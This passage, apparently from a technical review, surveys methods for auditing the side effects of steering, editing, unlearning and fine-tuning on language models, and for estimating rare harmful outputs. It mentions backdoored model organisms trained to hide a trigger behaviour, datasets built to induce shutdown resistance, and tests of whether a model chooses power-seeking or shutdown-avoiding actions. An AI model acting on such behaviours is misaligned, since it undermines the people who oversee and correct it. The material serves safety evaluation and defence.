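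The form of the answer matters as much as the topic. The usual score for the persona bank uses only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. The ten edits moved the 135 scores by about 0.015 on average. The score for statements about escaping from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running an AI system, moved by 0.011. Yet in free text the original model discussed isolation as a safety measure, while the edited one was more likely to describe it as imprisonment and argue for escape. The score for statements about neuroticism moved by 0.005, but the free text shifted from sympathetic first-person stories to diagnoses and questionnaire items. Pope and colleagues suspect that the question format of the edits caused the questionnaire style.

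Comparing free text can also miss shifts that the yes-or-no score detects. Unlearning lowered agreement with utilitarian statements by 0.089, about six times the average shift in the edited model, but the free-text comparison produced no validated difference in that category. Across all categories, the size of the shift in the yes-or-no score had almost no correlation with the AUC for any of the three interventions. It is therefore better to run both comparisons when resources allow.

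Some prompts reveal changes to a model better than others. When Pope and colleagues planted personas in a model, prompts about wanting a large following revealed 95% of them, compared with only 41% for prompts about conservative politics. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 ways of changing two Gemma 2 models, using prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish and a fixed set of 15 metrics that includes fluency, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, the intended effect often persisted, but the side effects tended to grow, with answers becoming less fluent and less relevant to the request. Testing only in English would therefore tend to make a steered model look better than it is for people who use other languages.

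A fixed set of metrics puts every method through the same test. It allowed the team to conclude that no method of altering activations produced the intended concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects overall. But such a comparison can find only the side effects its metrics measure, and limited resources narrow it further. The team ran the less resource-intensive benchmarks on all 500 of its steering targets, but ran the more intensive ones, including the jailbreak test, on only 50.

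### Replacing the judge

Pope and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. The table gives the average number of validated descriptions per bank.

| Intervention | Qwen3-Next | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on reasoning traces | 52.7 | 53.3 | 44.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 29.3 | 14.0 | 16.7 |
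| Unlearning Harry Potter | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

All three judges rank the interventions in the same order and detect the large changes in the retrained model, but they don't all detect the subtle ones. Across the three banks, Qwen3-Next validated ten differences in the Harry Potter model, while Gemini validated one and GPT-5 nano two. A tester who had picked Gemini could easily have concluded that the unlearning had no side effects worth mentioning.

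The statistical test limits false alarms whichever judge produces the scores, so most of the additional differences that Qwen3-Next validated are probably real differences that the other judges missed. A stronger judge might find more. The judges also disagree about which differences stand out. When two of them each selected the best fifth of the descriptions for a given model and bank, their selections overlapped by 18% to 67%.

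The number of validated differences also depends on GPT-5's instructions. By default, GPT-5 gets a running summary of the themes it has already covered and a request to look for something else. Without that request, it keeps finding the most obvious difference in group after group. In a test on the persona bank with Gemini as the judge, dropping the request doubled the number of validated descriptions for the edited model from 9 to 18, although the descriptions became slightly more alike. Several of the 41 validated descriptions may therefore describe the same drift, so they can't be counted as 41 separate side effects.

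### How common a difference has to be

Pope and colleagues warn that their method examines typical answers and may miss rare or adversarial failures. Their sample sizes give a rough idea of what counts as rare.

GPT-5 has to detect the difference from 20 of the changed model's answers. If a behaviour appears in 1% of the answers to a group of prompts, there is an 18% chance that it appears at least once in the 20 answers. For a behaviour that appears in 1 answer in 1,000, the chance is 2%.

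Suppose that GPT-5 describes the behaviour correctly anyway. If no other difference on the persona bank passes, the p-value has to meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00037. The judge scores at most 200 answers from each model. Even if the original model never shows the behaviour and the judge makes no mistakes, the behaviour has to appear in 12 of the changed model's 200 answers (6%) to pass. A behaviour with a rate of 1% would typically appear in two. The requirement loosens when many other differences pass, but not nearly enough for a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 1,000 to pass.

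A real judge gives noisy scores, and then the smallest AUC that passes is roughly

0.5 + z/√(3N)

where N is the number of answers that the judge scores for each description, and z grows with the number of groups because the correction becomes stricter. For 135 groups with 200 answers each, z is 3.37 and the AUC has to reach 0.64. If the tester splits the same budget over 270 groups with 100 answers each, z rises to 3.56 and the AUC has to reach 0.71. A broader bank covers more kinds of input, but at a fixed budget the tester can then detect only larger differences. To halve the detectable gap above 0.5 without changing the number of groups, the tester needs four times as many answers.

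The method cannot detect some side effects at any sample size, because it compares single answers of up to 112 tokens. For example, it cannot show that a model becomes hostile in the tenth turn of a conversation or makes mistakes at the end of a long report. Pope and colleagues suggest letting the judge see short conversations, and replacing the fixed bank of prompts with an adaptive search for prompts on which the models differ most.

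### Forecasting the side effects of steering

Tests would find more side effects if testers knew beforehand where they were likely. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, began by measuring side effects for 67 behaviours, including initiative, empathy, giving examples and refusing. They used three open models, Gemma 3 in two sizes and Qwen2.5 7B. They made a steering vector for each behaviour by subtracting the average activations on prompts that suppress it from the average on prompts that express it. In each model, around 50 of the 67 vectors reliably changed the intended behaviour.

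The team ran each vector on 96 prompts at five strengths and generated four answers per prompt at each strength, for a total of about 128,000 answers per model. A language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The team then fitted a straight line to each behaviour's scores as the strength increased. They calculated the side effect of steering one behaviour on another by multiplying the slope of this line by the range of strengths.

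Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, an average of 22 to 33 for each vector. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, about twice the smallest effect the test could usually detect. The number of side effects varied a lot between vectors. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, and steering towards detecting harmful intent changed 9.

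A single pattern, a shift between elaborate and terse answers, accounts for about 64% of the variation in these effects. A tester can detect this shift with almost any prompt, but roughly half of the significant side effects lie mostly outside the pattern. In the two Gemma models, these include much of the change in safety behaviours such as refusing, so a tester who checks only how elaborate the answers are would miss important changes.

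Developers sometimes estimate side effects by measuring the angle between two steering vectors. If the vector for concise answers is almost perpendicular to the vector for refusing, they assume that steering towards concision will leave refusals alone. Ong and colleagues found that the best version of this check explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that two vectors have a single angle between them, but steering with each can affect the other's behaviour differently. Steering the smaller Gemma model towards thoroughness made it more open about uncertainty, but steering it towards openness about uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. A vector's similarity to the refusal vector also showed no positive correlation with its measured effect on refusals.

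Their own forecast treats the two behaviours differently. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

(W vᵢ) · rⱼ

The steering vector is vᵢ. The matrix W uses activations at the layer where steering is applied to predict activations four or five layers later. The vector rⱼ is a probe, a linear formula that estimates the judge's score for behaviour j from the activations at that later layer. Multiplying vᵢ by W estimates the effect of steering on the later layer's activations, and the product with rⱼ estimates how much that effect changes the score. The team fitted W and the probes on only 1,300 to 2,000 answers from the unsteered model, so the forecast needs less than 2% of the answers used in the full measurement.

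Among the tenth of pairs with the strongest forecasts, the predicted direction was right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Size was harder to predict. The rank correlation between forecast and measurement was between 0.27 and 0.39, while measurement noise alone would have limited it to about 0.8 to 0.9. Looking up how strongly each behaviour has reacted to other steering vectors is a better way to find the largest effects, but it requires the 128,000 answers that the forecast was meant to make unnecessary. These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model with reliable probes. On the full list, the correlations drop to between 0.16 and 0.30.

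Another way to steer uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction, and adding that direction to the activations steers the model. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured 300 features in each of four models. A feature steers cleanly if it shifts the next-token probabilities similarly in different contexts and few other features change along with it. Duan tried to predict both properties without steering, from facts such as how close the feature's direction is to others in the dictionary and how often the feature is active at the same time as others.

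Features that were forecast to steer cleanly did steer more cleanly on new text, but the benefit differed between models. In GPT-2 small, their effects were more consistent across contexts and they moved other features less. Pythia 70M showed the gain in consistency without a confirmed reduction in the movement of other features, Llama 3.1 8B showed the reverse, and Gemma 2 2B showed only a partial benefit. The most informative facts about a feature also differed between models. A developer could use such a forecast to choose between two features, but would have to validate it again for each new model. The tests used short Wikipedia passages and measured movements inside the network, so they don't establish whether users would notice any change in behaviour.

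### Forecasting side effects from training data

A forecast of the effects of fine-tuning has to start from the training data, because there is no steering vector to examine. Ye and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Transluce, built a large collection of datasets for testing such forecasts. They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, encouraging drunk driving and speaking as if it were the 19th century. They searched for datasets that cause one of these behaviours, resemble ordinary training data, and give a reader no hint of the effect.

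One search method imitates evolution. A language model writes a short specification of a dataset and generates about 150 examples from it. A program then fine-tunes a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, on the examples, measures the behaviour, and varies the most successful specifications for the next round. This and three other methods produced 9,119 candidate datasets. A stronger judge confirmed that the behaviour had become more frequent after training on 6,575 of them. One of these datasets consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

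In the study that produced the 63% and 86% figures, the researchers had to pick one of the eight behaviours for each dataset. Random guessing would have been right half the time because each dataset caused about half of the eight behaviours on average. If only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counts as correct, the researchers were right in 21% of trials and the language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Most of the other answers that counted towards the model's 86% were "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets caused. So 57% is a better guide than 86% to how well a model can foresee a specific side effect. The study was small, though, with 21 researchers and 168 predictions.

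A real developer doesn't have a list of eight behaviours to choose from, so Ye and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name four possible side effects of each dataset without a list. At least one guess was at least partly right for 81% of the datasets, in a collection designed to make guessing hard. Guessing without a list may be the most practical use of prediction, because it gives the developer suggestions for behaviours that nobody had thought of testing, and the developer can write a judge for each.

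The accuracy of a forecast based only on the data is limited by how consistently the data has the same effect. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets caused their behaviour in all five. The share was 84% among datasets whose effect the forecasting models had predicted correctly, and 53% among those that all the forecasting models had got wrong. The effects that are hardest to predict therefore also seem to depend more on the model being fine-tuned. Some datasets did not reproduce their effect when the team fine-tuned the same model on them again. A forecast based only on the data would be the same for both runs, so it would be wrong about one of them.

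### What a low forecast is worth

Forecasts can help a tester with limited time find large side effects, defined here as the strongest tenth of all those measured. Based on figures from Ong and colleagues, a tester who checks only the tenth of pairs with the strongest forecasts would find 18% to 23% of the large effects, about twice as many as by picking pairs at random. A tester who checks the top half would find 62% to 69%.

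The bottom half then still contains 31% to 38% of the large side effects. A pair picked at random has, by definition, a 10% chance of being one of them, and a pair in the bottom half has a chance of about 6% to 8% (0.31 × 10%/0.5 to 0.38 × 10%/0.5). A low rank is therefore a reason to test a pair later, but only weak evidence that the pair is safe.

Better forecasts would lower these numbers, but some side effects would remain out of reach. A behaviour missing from the list is not ranked. A probe must be trained on ordinary answers by the original model, so it cannot learn to predict a behaviour that never occurs in them. The formula of Ong and colleagues also assumes that a push in the activations carries over to later layers in proportion to its strength. In their measurements, a straight line did not fit for 12% to 23% of the prompts, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The deviations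 were small on average, but a linear forecast would be wrong about a behaviour that appears suddenly above a certain strength.

The tester can check the forecast by reserving some tests for low-ranked pairs drawn at random. If 7% of them have a large side effect, 30 draws will reveal at least one about 89% of the time. If 300 draws reveal none, the rule of three puts the share of large effects among the low-ranked pairs at 1% or less. This bound applies to the group as a whole, so any untested pair in it could still have a large effect. The ranking also doesn't account for how much harm a side effect would do. For example, if the effect of a friendlier tone on advice about overdoses is ranked low, it should still be tested before many pairs ranked much higher.

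## Measuring outputs too rare for ordinary sampling

When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers per request from Llama 3.1 8B, the share of the 313 harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose sharply. It also rose sharply in the other four models they tested. The table gives the shares.

| Model | Single most probable answer | At least one of 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
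| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request counts in the last column if even one of its 10,000 answers is flagged, so a very accurate judge could still inflate that column's figures. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 refusals would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. The judge did better than that on Olmo's answers, since 82% of the requests got no flags. If it was equally accurate on every request, its false-positive rate was at most about 1 in 50,000. Llama's answers may be harder to judge. One answer that counted as harmful warned that fake passports are illegal, then listed general steps for making one, and got the lowest score above the cut-off.

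Ordinary sampling can measure such rates, but the number of answers needed grows quickly as the behaviour gets rarer. If an answer shows the behaviour with probability q, the estimate from N answers has a relative standard error of about 1/√(Nq). An error of 10% therefore requires 100/q answers, which is a million for a rate of 1 in 10,000. Yang and colleagues point out that a rate of one in a billion requires 10¹¹ answers.

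In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton started the search for less compute-intensive methods with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They simplified the problem by having the model always output its most probable next token, so that only the inputs are random. The task is to estimate how often the output is one particular token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same setting for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Most later methods instead fix the prompt and study the random variation in the answers.

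### Amplifying the difference between two models

The cheapest way to see a rare change is to exaggerate it. A language model computes a score called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary and then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to the other tokens. In 2025, Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposed sampling from

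ℓ_amp = ℓ₂ + α(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logits of the original and the changed model, and α is a positive number that sets the strength. After each token, both models run again on the longer text.

Amplification gives each token the weight p₂ · (p₂/p₁)^α and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the intervention raised a token's probability from p₁ = 0.1% to p₂ = 1%. With α = 1, amplification raises it to about 9%. Small boosts also multiply over the length of an answer, so doubling the probability of each of seven tokens makes the whole phrase 128 times as likely.

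Goodfire tested this on a diluted form of emergent misalignment. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then gave it an unrelated prompt from a user who was fed up with her husband. About 1 in 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful. With amplification at α = 0.3, the rate was 1 in 30. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer would need about 30,000 ordinary answers or 90 amplified ones.

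Part of that increase may come from the judge mislabeling answers as harmful. One amplified answer it counted as harmful begins to recommend getting a gun, but another suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

Amplification can also give early warning during training. Before a round of reinforcement learning, the small model OLMo 2 1B refused a request for a hurtful remark in all of 50,000 answers. After the round, it complied in 1 of 100 answers. When 5% of the round was complete, the model still refused all 50,000 times, but the amplified version complied in 1 of 25 answers.

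This example also shows why an amplified rate can't be used as an estimate of the real one. By the rule of three, 50,000 refusals imply a real rate below about 1 in 17,000, so the amplified rate was at least 600 times too high. Goodfire describes the method as a tool for detecting behaviours and warns that it overestimates their frequency. The right α also varies from case to case, because the behaviour stays rare if α is too small and the answers stop making sense if it is too large. The team used 0.3 for the medical advice and 20 for the early stage of reinforcement learning, where the two models still differed very little.

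A third experiment used a *model organism*, a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour. This one repeats a hateful phrase whenever a marker word appears in the prompt. On prompts without the marker, the phrase appeared in about 1 in 5,000 answers, and amplification with α = 1 raised that to 1 in 50. The method worked because the training was imperfect and the phrase sometimes appeared without the marker. A better-hidden behaviour might leave too little to amplify.

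*Singular value decomposition* offers a way to isolate the change in the weights themselves. For one layer of the network, let ΔW be the matrix of differences between the changed and the original weights. The decomposition writes it as a sum of simple matrices, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the dominant direction, which tends to isolate the implanted behaviour. The test covered 56 model organisms with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, all trained not to confess. Keeping only the dominant direction beat earlier methods by a wide margin on models trained on synthetic documents, but barely helped on those trained on conversation transcripts. Amplifying logit differences worked about as well and did not require the original model, because a reference model with a safety prompt could replace it.

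These results are probably better than an audit of side effects would achieve. In a model organism, the hidden behaviour is the main thing training was meant to teach, whereas a side effect accompanies an intended change that may be much larger. The dominant direction of ΔW may then contain mostly the intended change, and truncation could discard the side effect. Amplified answers will also exaggerate the intended change, which the auditor has to look past to find the side effect.

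### Importance sampling

Amplification makes a behaviour frequent without revealing how frequent it was. *Importance sampling* recovers the original rate by weighting each answer. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model under test gives answer y to prompt x. Let s(y | x) be the same probability in a second model that shows the behaviour more often. The tester draws N answers y₁, …, y_N from the second model and computes

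q̂ = (1/N) · Σ J(x, yᵢ) · p(yᵢ | x) / s(yᵢ | x)

where J is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. An answer that the second model gives a thousand times too often counts for only a thousandth.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. The expected value of each term is Σ s(y | x) · [p(y | x)/s(y | x)] · J(x, y), summed over all answers. The factor s cancels, leaving Σ p(y | x) · J(x, y), which is the elicitation probability q. This requires only that the second model give a non-zero probability to every answer that shows the behaviour and that the model under test could produce.

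#### How the estimate goes wrong

An estimation method that is right on average is of little use if a typical estimate is far off. Suppose a model insults users in 1 of 10,000 answers. A tenth of these insults are blunt (probability 10⁻⁵) and the rest are sarcastic (9 × 10⁻⁵). The tester builds a second model that gives blunt insults in half of its answers and sarcastic ones in one in a million. A blunt insult then has a weight of 10⁻⁵/0.5 = 0.00002, and a sarcastic one has a weight of 9 × 10⁻⁵/10⁻⁶ = 90.

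In 999 of 1,000 tests with a thousand answers each, the tester sees about 500 blunt insults and no sarcastic ones, and estimates a rate of 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. These insults all have the same weight, so the calculated standard error is only 3% of the estimate. In the remaining test, a single sarcastic insult adds 90/1,000 to the estimate, raising it to 9%, or 900 times the true rate. The average over all the tests is correct, but no single test gives a usable estimate.

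Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

Var(q̂) = (q²/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the rate of the behaviour in the second model. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two models distribute probability among the answers that show the behaviour. D is zero if the second model makes every such answer more likely by the same factor. In the example, r is 0.5, so the first term is 1, while D/r is about 810,000. The variance is 81 times what it would be if the tester had sampled the model under test.

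The tester can't rely on the data to reveal this, because D depends mostly on answers that the second model rarely gives, and those are missing from the sample. A common diagnostic, the effective sample size (Σw)²/Σw², uses only the weights w of the sampled answers, so it would look perfect for the 500 blunt insults. Longer answers add to the difficulty because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the two models differ by 10% at each of 100 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight differs from 1 by a factor of almost 14,000.

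#### Building the second model by steering

For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues create their second model by partly removing a direction in the activations linked to refusal. They then bring it closer to the model under test by mixing the two models' probabilities at each token, by letting the second model write only the beginning of an answer before the model under test takes over, or both. Switching models works because a refusal is usually decided early and every token after the switch has a probability ratio of exactly 1. The team chooses how much of the direction to remove, how to mix the probabilities and when to switch by testing combinations on a tenth of the requests.

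With 1,000 answers per request, most of the method's estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The paper reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, and that 500 are enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, each tested on 20 harmless but leading questions. Its advantage over ordinary sampling was greater for flattery, the rarer of the two.

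The lowest rate above zero that those 10,000 ordinary answers can show is 1 in 10,000, and the team left requests with no harmful answers out of the comparison. Even a measured rate of 1 in 1,000 rests on only ten cases, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The paper nevertheless reports much smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4's probability of helping someone make another person feel inferior because of their gender. Nobody can check that figure by ordinary sampling. The estimate could be right, or the steered model could have missed the most common way in which Phi-4 would comply. For Qwen2.5 7B, the estimate was exactly zero for the same request but 14% for one of the request's 25 rewordings.

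#### Training the second model

Yang and colleagues wanted to test estimates at much lower rates, so they needed events whose true probability they could calculate. They chose the appearance of a particular token in an answer of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. At each step, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Adding up the chosen token's probabilities until it appears or the answer ends, then averaging over many sampled answers, gives a precise estimate even if the token never appears in the samples. The true rates in their tests go down to 10⁻⁹.

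Their method, Iterative Unalignment, produces the second model by fine-tuning a copy of the model under test. The training maximises

S − λR

where S rewards the copy for making the target token likely at every step, and R penalises it for moving away from the original's next-token probabilities. The program adjusts λ as it goes. If the weights of the sampled answers become too uneven, λ rises and holds the copy closer to the original.

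The tests on GPT-2 used 50-token answers and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Estimating these probabilities to within a factor of ten in 95% of attempts took about 92 million answers with ordinary sampling and about 1,100 with the trained copy. Including the time spent training the copy, the method was about 950 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. On Gemma 2, which is about twenty times larger than GPT-2, the trained copy needed 1,445 ten-token answers, compared with 135 million for ordinary sampling.

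The gains shrink for events that can happen in more ways. When three given words all had to appear in any order, the method needed at best 196 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, or 11 times less computing with the training included. For the most common of these combinations, with a probability of 0.7%, training a copy took over a hundred times more computing than ordinary sampling, so the method saves computing only when the event is rare enough.

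A harmful behaviour is also far more complex than a token. Researchers must define the training signal S before anyone has seen the behaviour, and S should favour every form the behaviour can take. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary condition. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and delete important data, S could reward the delete command alone. This would also produce harmless attempts to delete data without the permissions, but the judge can discard those. However, if S overlooks some way of deleting data, the penalty R cannot correct the omission.

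### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Splitting methods avoid the second model and its weights. They rely on the fact that a very unlikely outcome can be a series of moderately unlikely steps. If a score v measures how close a case is to the event, and L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K are rising thresholds with L_K marking the event itself, then

P(v ≥ L_K) = P(v ≥ L₁) · P(v ≥ L₂ | v ≥ L₁) · … · P(v ≥ L_K | v ≥ L_{K−1})

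If an event requires passing six thresholds in turn, and a tenth of the cases that reach each threshold pass it, the event has a probability of one in a million. A program can estimate the fraction that passes each threshold from a thousand cases. After each threshold, it drops the cases that fell short, copies the ones that passed, and varies the copies at random so that they differ.

Parulekar and Liu apply this method to Wu and Hilton's problem. Importance sampling often found no rare inputs, which made the estimate zero. Wu and Hilton also tried splitting each of the model's internal activations into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then recombining parts from different inputs to turn n real cases into n² artificial ones. Recombining parts this way assumes that the two parts are independent, and it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Parulekar and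 Liu instead move through the activations one threshold at a time. Their randomly varied copies come from a statistical model fitted to the activations, not from real text, so their estimate is only as good as that model.

Which method is better depends on how one weights errors. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, splitting was more accurate in one-layer and four-layer transformers and roughly tied with recombination in a two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could do better because its errors were mostly overestimates, which a safety team may reasonably prefer.

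The usual measure of error, the squared relative error, penalizes overestimates more heavily than underestimates. An estimate ten times too high scores 81, while an estimate of zero scores only 1. Yang and colleagues found that one method's apparent improvement over ordinary sampling was largest for an event with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, even though the method's estimates of that probability were scattered and mostly too low. A published efficiency gain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure of error was used.

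#### Copying promising beginnings

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to answers as the model writes them. The program might start 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. After some tokens, it pauses and sorts the unfinished answers into bins by how likely they seem to lead to the behaviour. It then copies answers in the sparse bins and drops some in the crowded ones, without changing any bin's total weight.

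Suppose 990 of the beginnings look ordinary and 10 look promising, and the program continues with 500 of each. The 500 promising ones share a total weight of 0.01, so each has 0.00002. If 25 of them end in the behaviour, the estimate is 25 × 0.00002 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Without the copying, the 10 promising beginnings would have produced half a case on average.

The estimate is unbiased however the program sorts the beginnings, but bad sorting makes it less accurate than ordinary sampling. In a test on a very small model, about 1 in 80,000 of the children's stories it wrote was toxic. Sorting by the model's internal activations at first and by a toxicity score later made the method about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout made it only 0.38 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, because the first few words of a story rarely show whether it will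 become toxic. Sorting into random bins made it 0.18 times as efficient. Even with the best sorting, estimates from 14,336 answers had a standard deviation larger than the true rate.

Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B. In the three categories they report for this model, their method came closer to the reference rates than Angell and colleagues' method did. But those rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%. Even at 0.25%, ordinary sampling would find two or three cases in 1,024 answers, the number they used, so the test provides little evidence about how well their method measures rates of one in a million.

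The method's more important advantage for side effects is that a tester can later change the definition of the behaviour and judge the same answers again, because they all come from the model under test. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, the event became about seven times as common, and their best estimates from the reused answers were within about 2% of the new rate. Importance sampling with a second model built for the old definition gave an estimate 58% too low, because that model seldom wrote the milder stories that now counted as toxic.

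### Extrapolating to larger numbers of prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study rare prompts rather than rare answers. They try to predict the highest elicitation probability among, say, 100,000 prompts from a sample of a thousand whose probabilities are all low. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 in n prompts reaches or exceeds, so that Q(100) marks the top 1% of prompts and Q(1,000) the top 0.1%.

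The team gives each prompt the score ψ = −ln(−ln q), which stretches out the differences between very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with record highs, describes a few shapes that the upper end of a distribution usually approaches. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is a straight line in that score. With ln(1/n) = aψ + b and a negative slope a, this leads to

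−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where k = −1/a and C is another constant. The program fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of prompts have at least a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing the output, and the top 0.1% have at least a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. The next two steps give 4 × 2/3 = 2.67 and 2.67 × 2/3 = 1.78, so the top 0.001% should start at 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%. If a service receives 100,000 prompts, about one of them should reach that level, even though the tester never saw a prompt with a probability above roughly 1 in 10,000.

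The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. In a test with 1,000 prompts, the top 0.1% is a single prompt.

| Measured start of the top 0.1% | Forecast for the top 0.001% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9% |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on prompts asking Claude models for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the instructions, which takes a single run of the model. The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts. With the new method, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.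 If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, so the forecast's tendency to overestimate is an advantage, but a developer who relied on it would still be too optimistic in about a third of cases.

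The forecasts were more accurate in other tests. The team gave a Claude model different system prompts, such as instructions to act as a health assistant, and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which increased its power or kept it from being shut down. The forecasts of the highest probability, across system prompts, that it would choose that action were off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 0.5, the error was 0.14. For all of these results, the team assumed that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. It did not study what happens when they don't, and the largest deployments it simulated were a thousand times the size of the test.

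#### Extrapolating from a less safe model

*Logit path extrapolation* (2026) forecasts the rate for a single prompt. It starts from a version of the model with the refusal direction removed and mixes the two sets of logits:

ℓ(α) = α · ℓ_tested + (1 − α) · ℓ_unsafe

The mixed model is the unsafe version at α = 0 and the model under test at α = 1. The tester measures how often it complies at values of α where compliance is still common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to α = 1. If the mixed model complies in 10% of answers at α = 0.5, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.7, the rate falls tenfold with each increase of 0.1, and the forecast for the model under test is one in a million.

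The first test used Qwen 3 4B and harmful requests that it had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to separate the requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 answers from those it would never comply with. Logit path extrapolation did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. But a method can sort requests correctly even if its forecast rates are wrong, and the straight line was observed in one pair of models, with no theory to explain it.

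The method also shares a weakness with importance sampling. If the unsafe version produces only blunt insults, the rate along the path mostly reflects those. In the earlier example, the line would give an estimate of about 1 in 100,000 and miss the sarcastic insults that make up nine tenths of the total.

### Using these methods to audit side effects

Most of these methods measure one model, whereas a side effect is a difference between two. Importance sampling can estimate the difference directly, using the same answers for both:

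q₂ − q₁ ≈ (1/N) · Σ J(x, yᵢ) · [p₂(yᵢ | x) − p₁(yᵢ | x)] / s(yᵢ | x)

If the judge wrongly flags an answer that the original and the changed model are equally likely to give, the bracket in the formula is zero and the mistake has no effect. Mistakes still matter if the intervention made the wrongly flagged answers more common, as a change in style might. The formula also works with one answer to each of many prompts drawn from expected use, in which case it estimates the average difference over that use.

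The second model s has to cover every way that either model can show the behaviour. A tester who builds it by steering the original model may miss a way that only the changed model has learned, which is the kind of side effect the audit is meant to find. A safer method is to draw half of the answers from a steered version of each model and use the average of their two probabilities as s. All of this requires access to both models' probabilities, and steering requires access to the weights, so outsiders can't do it for a model they reach only through a chat window.

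Forecasts are less suited to comparing models. Even a predicted worst case ten times higher for the changed model than for the original is within the typical error of the Gumbel method. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose which of two models would find a more dangerous prompt for the same money. They chose correctly in 63% of cases, compared with the 54% they would have achieved by always choosing the more frequent winner. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of a hundred, accuracy rose to 79%. A forecast may therefore reveal a drastic side effect but will usually miss a doubling in probability.

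Nearly all of these methods also need someone to name the behaviour first. The judge, the steering direction and the training signal S are each specific to one behaviour, so a precise estimate of the rate of insults gives no information about the rate of medical errors. Amplification is a partial exception, because a tester can generate amplified answers to ordinary prompts and look for anything odd without a list of behaviours. A sensible audit would use amplification to find candidate behaviours, then write a judge for each one and estimate the behaviour's rate under both models. Candidates that don't show up in the second step may be products of the amplification, or real but too rare for the estimate to detect.

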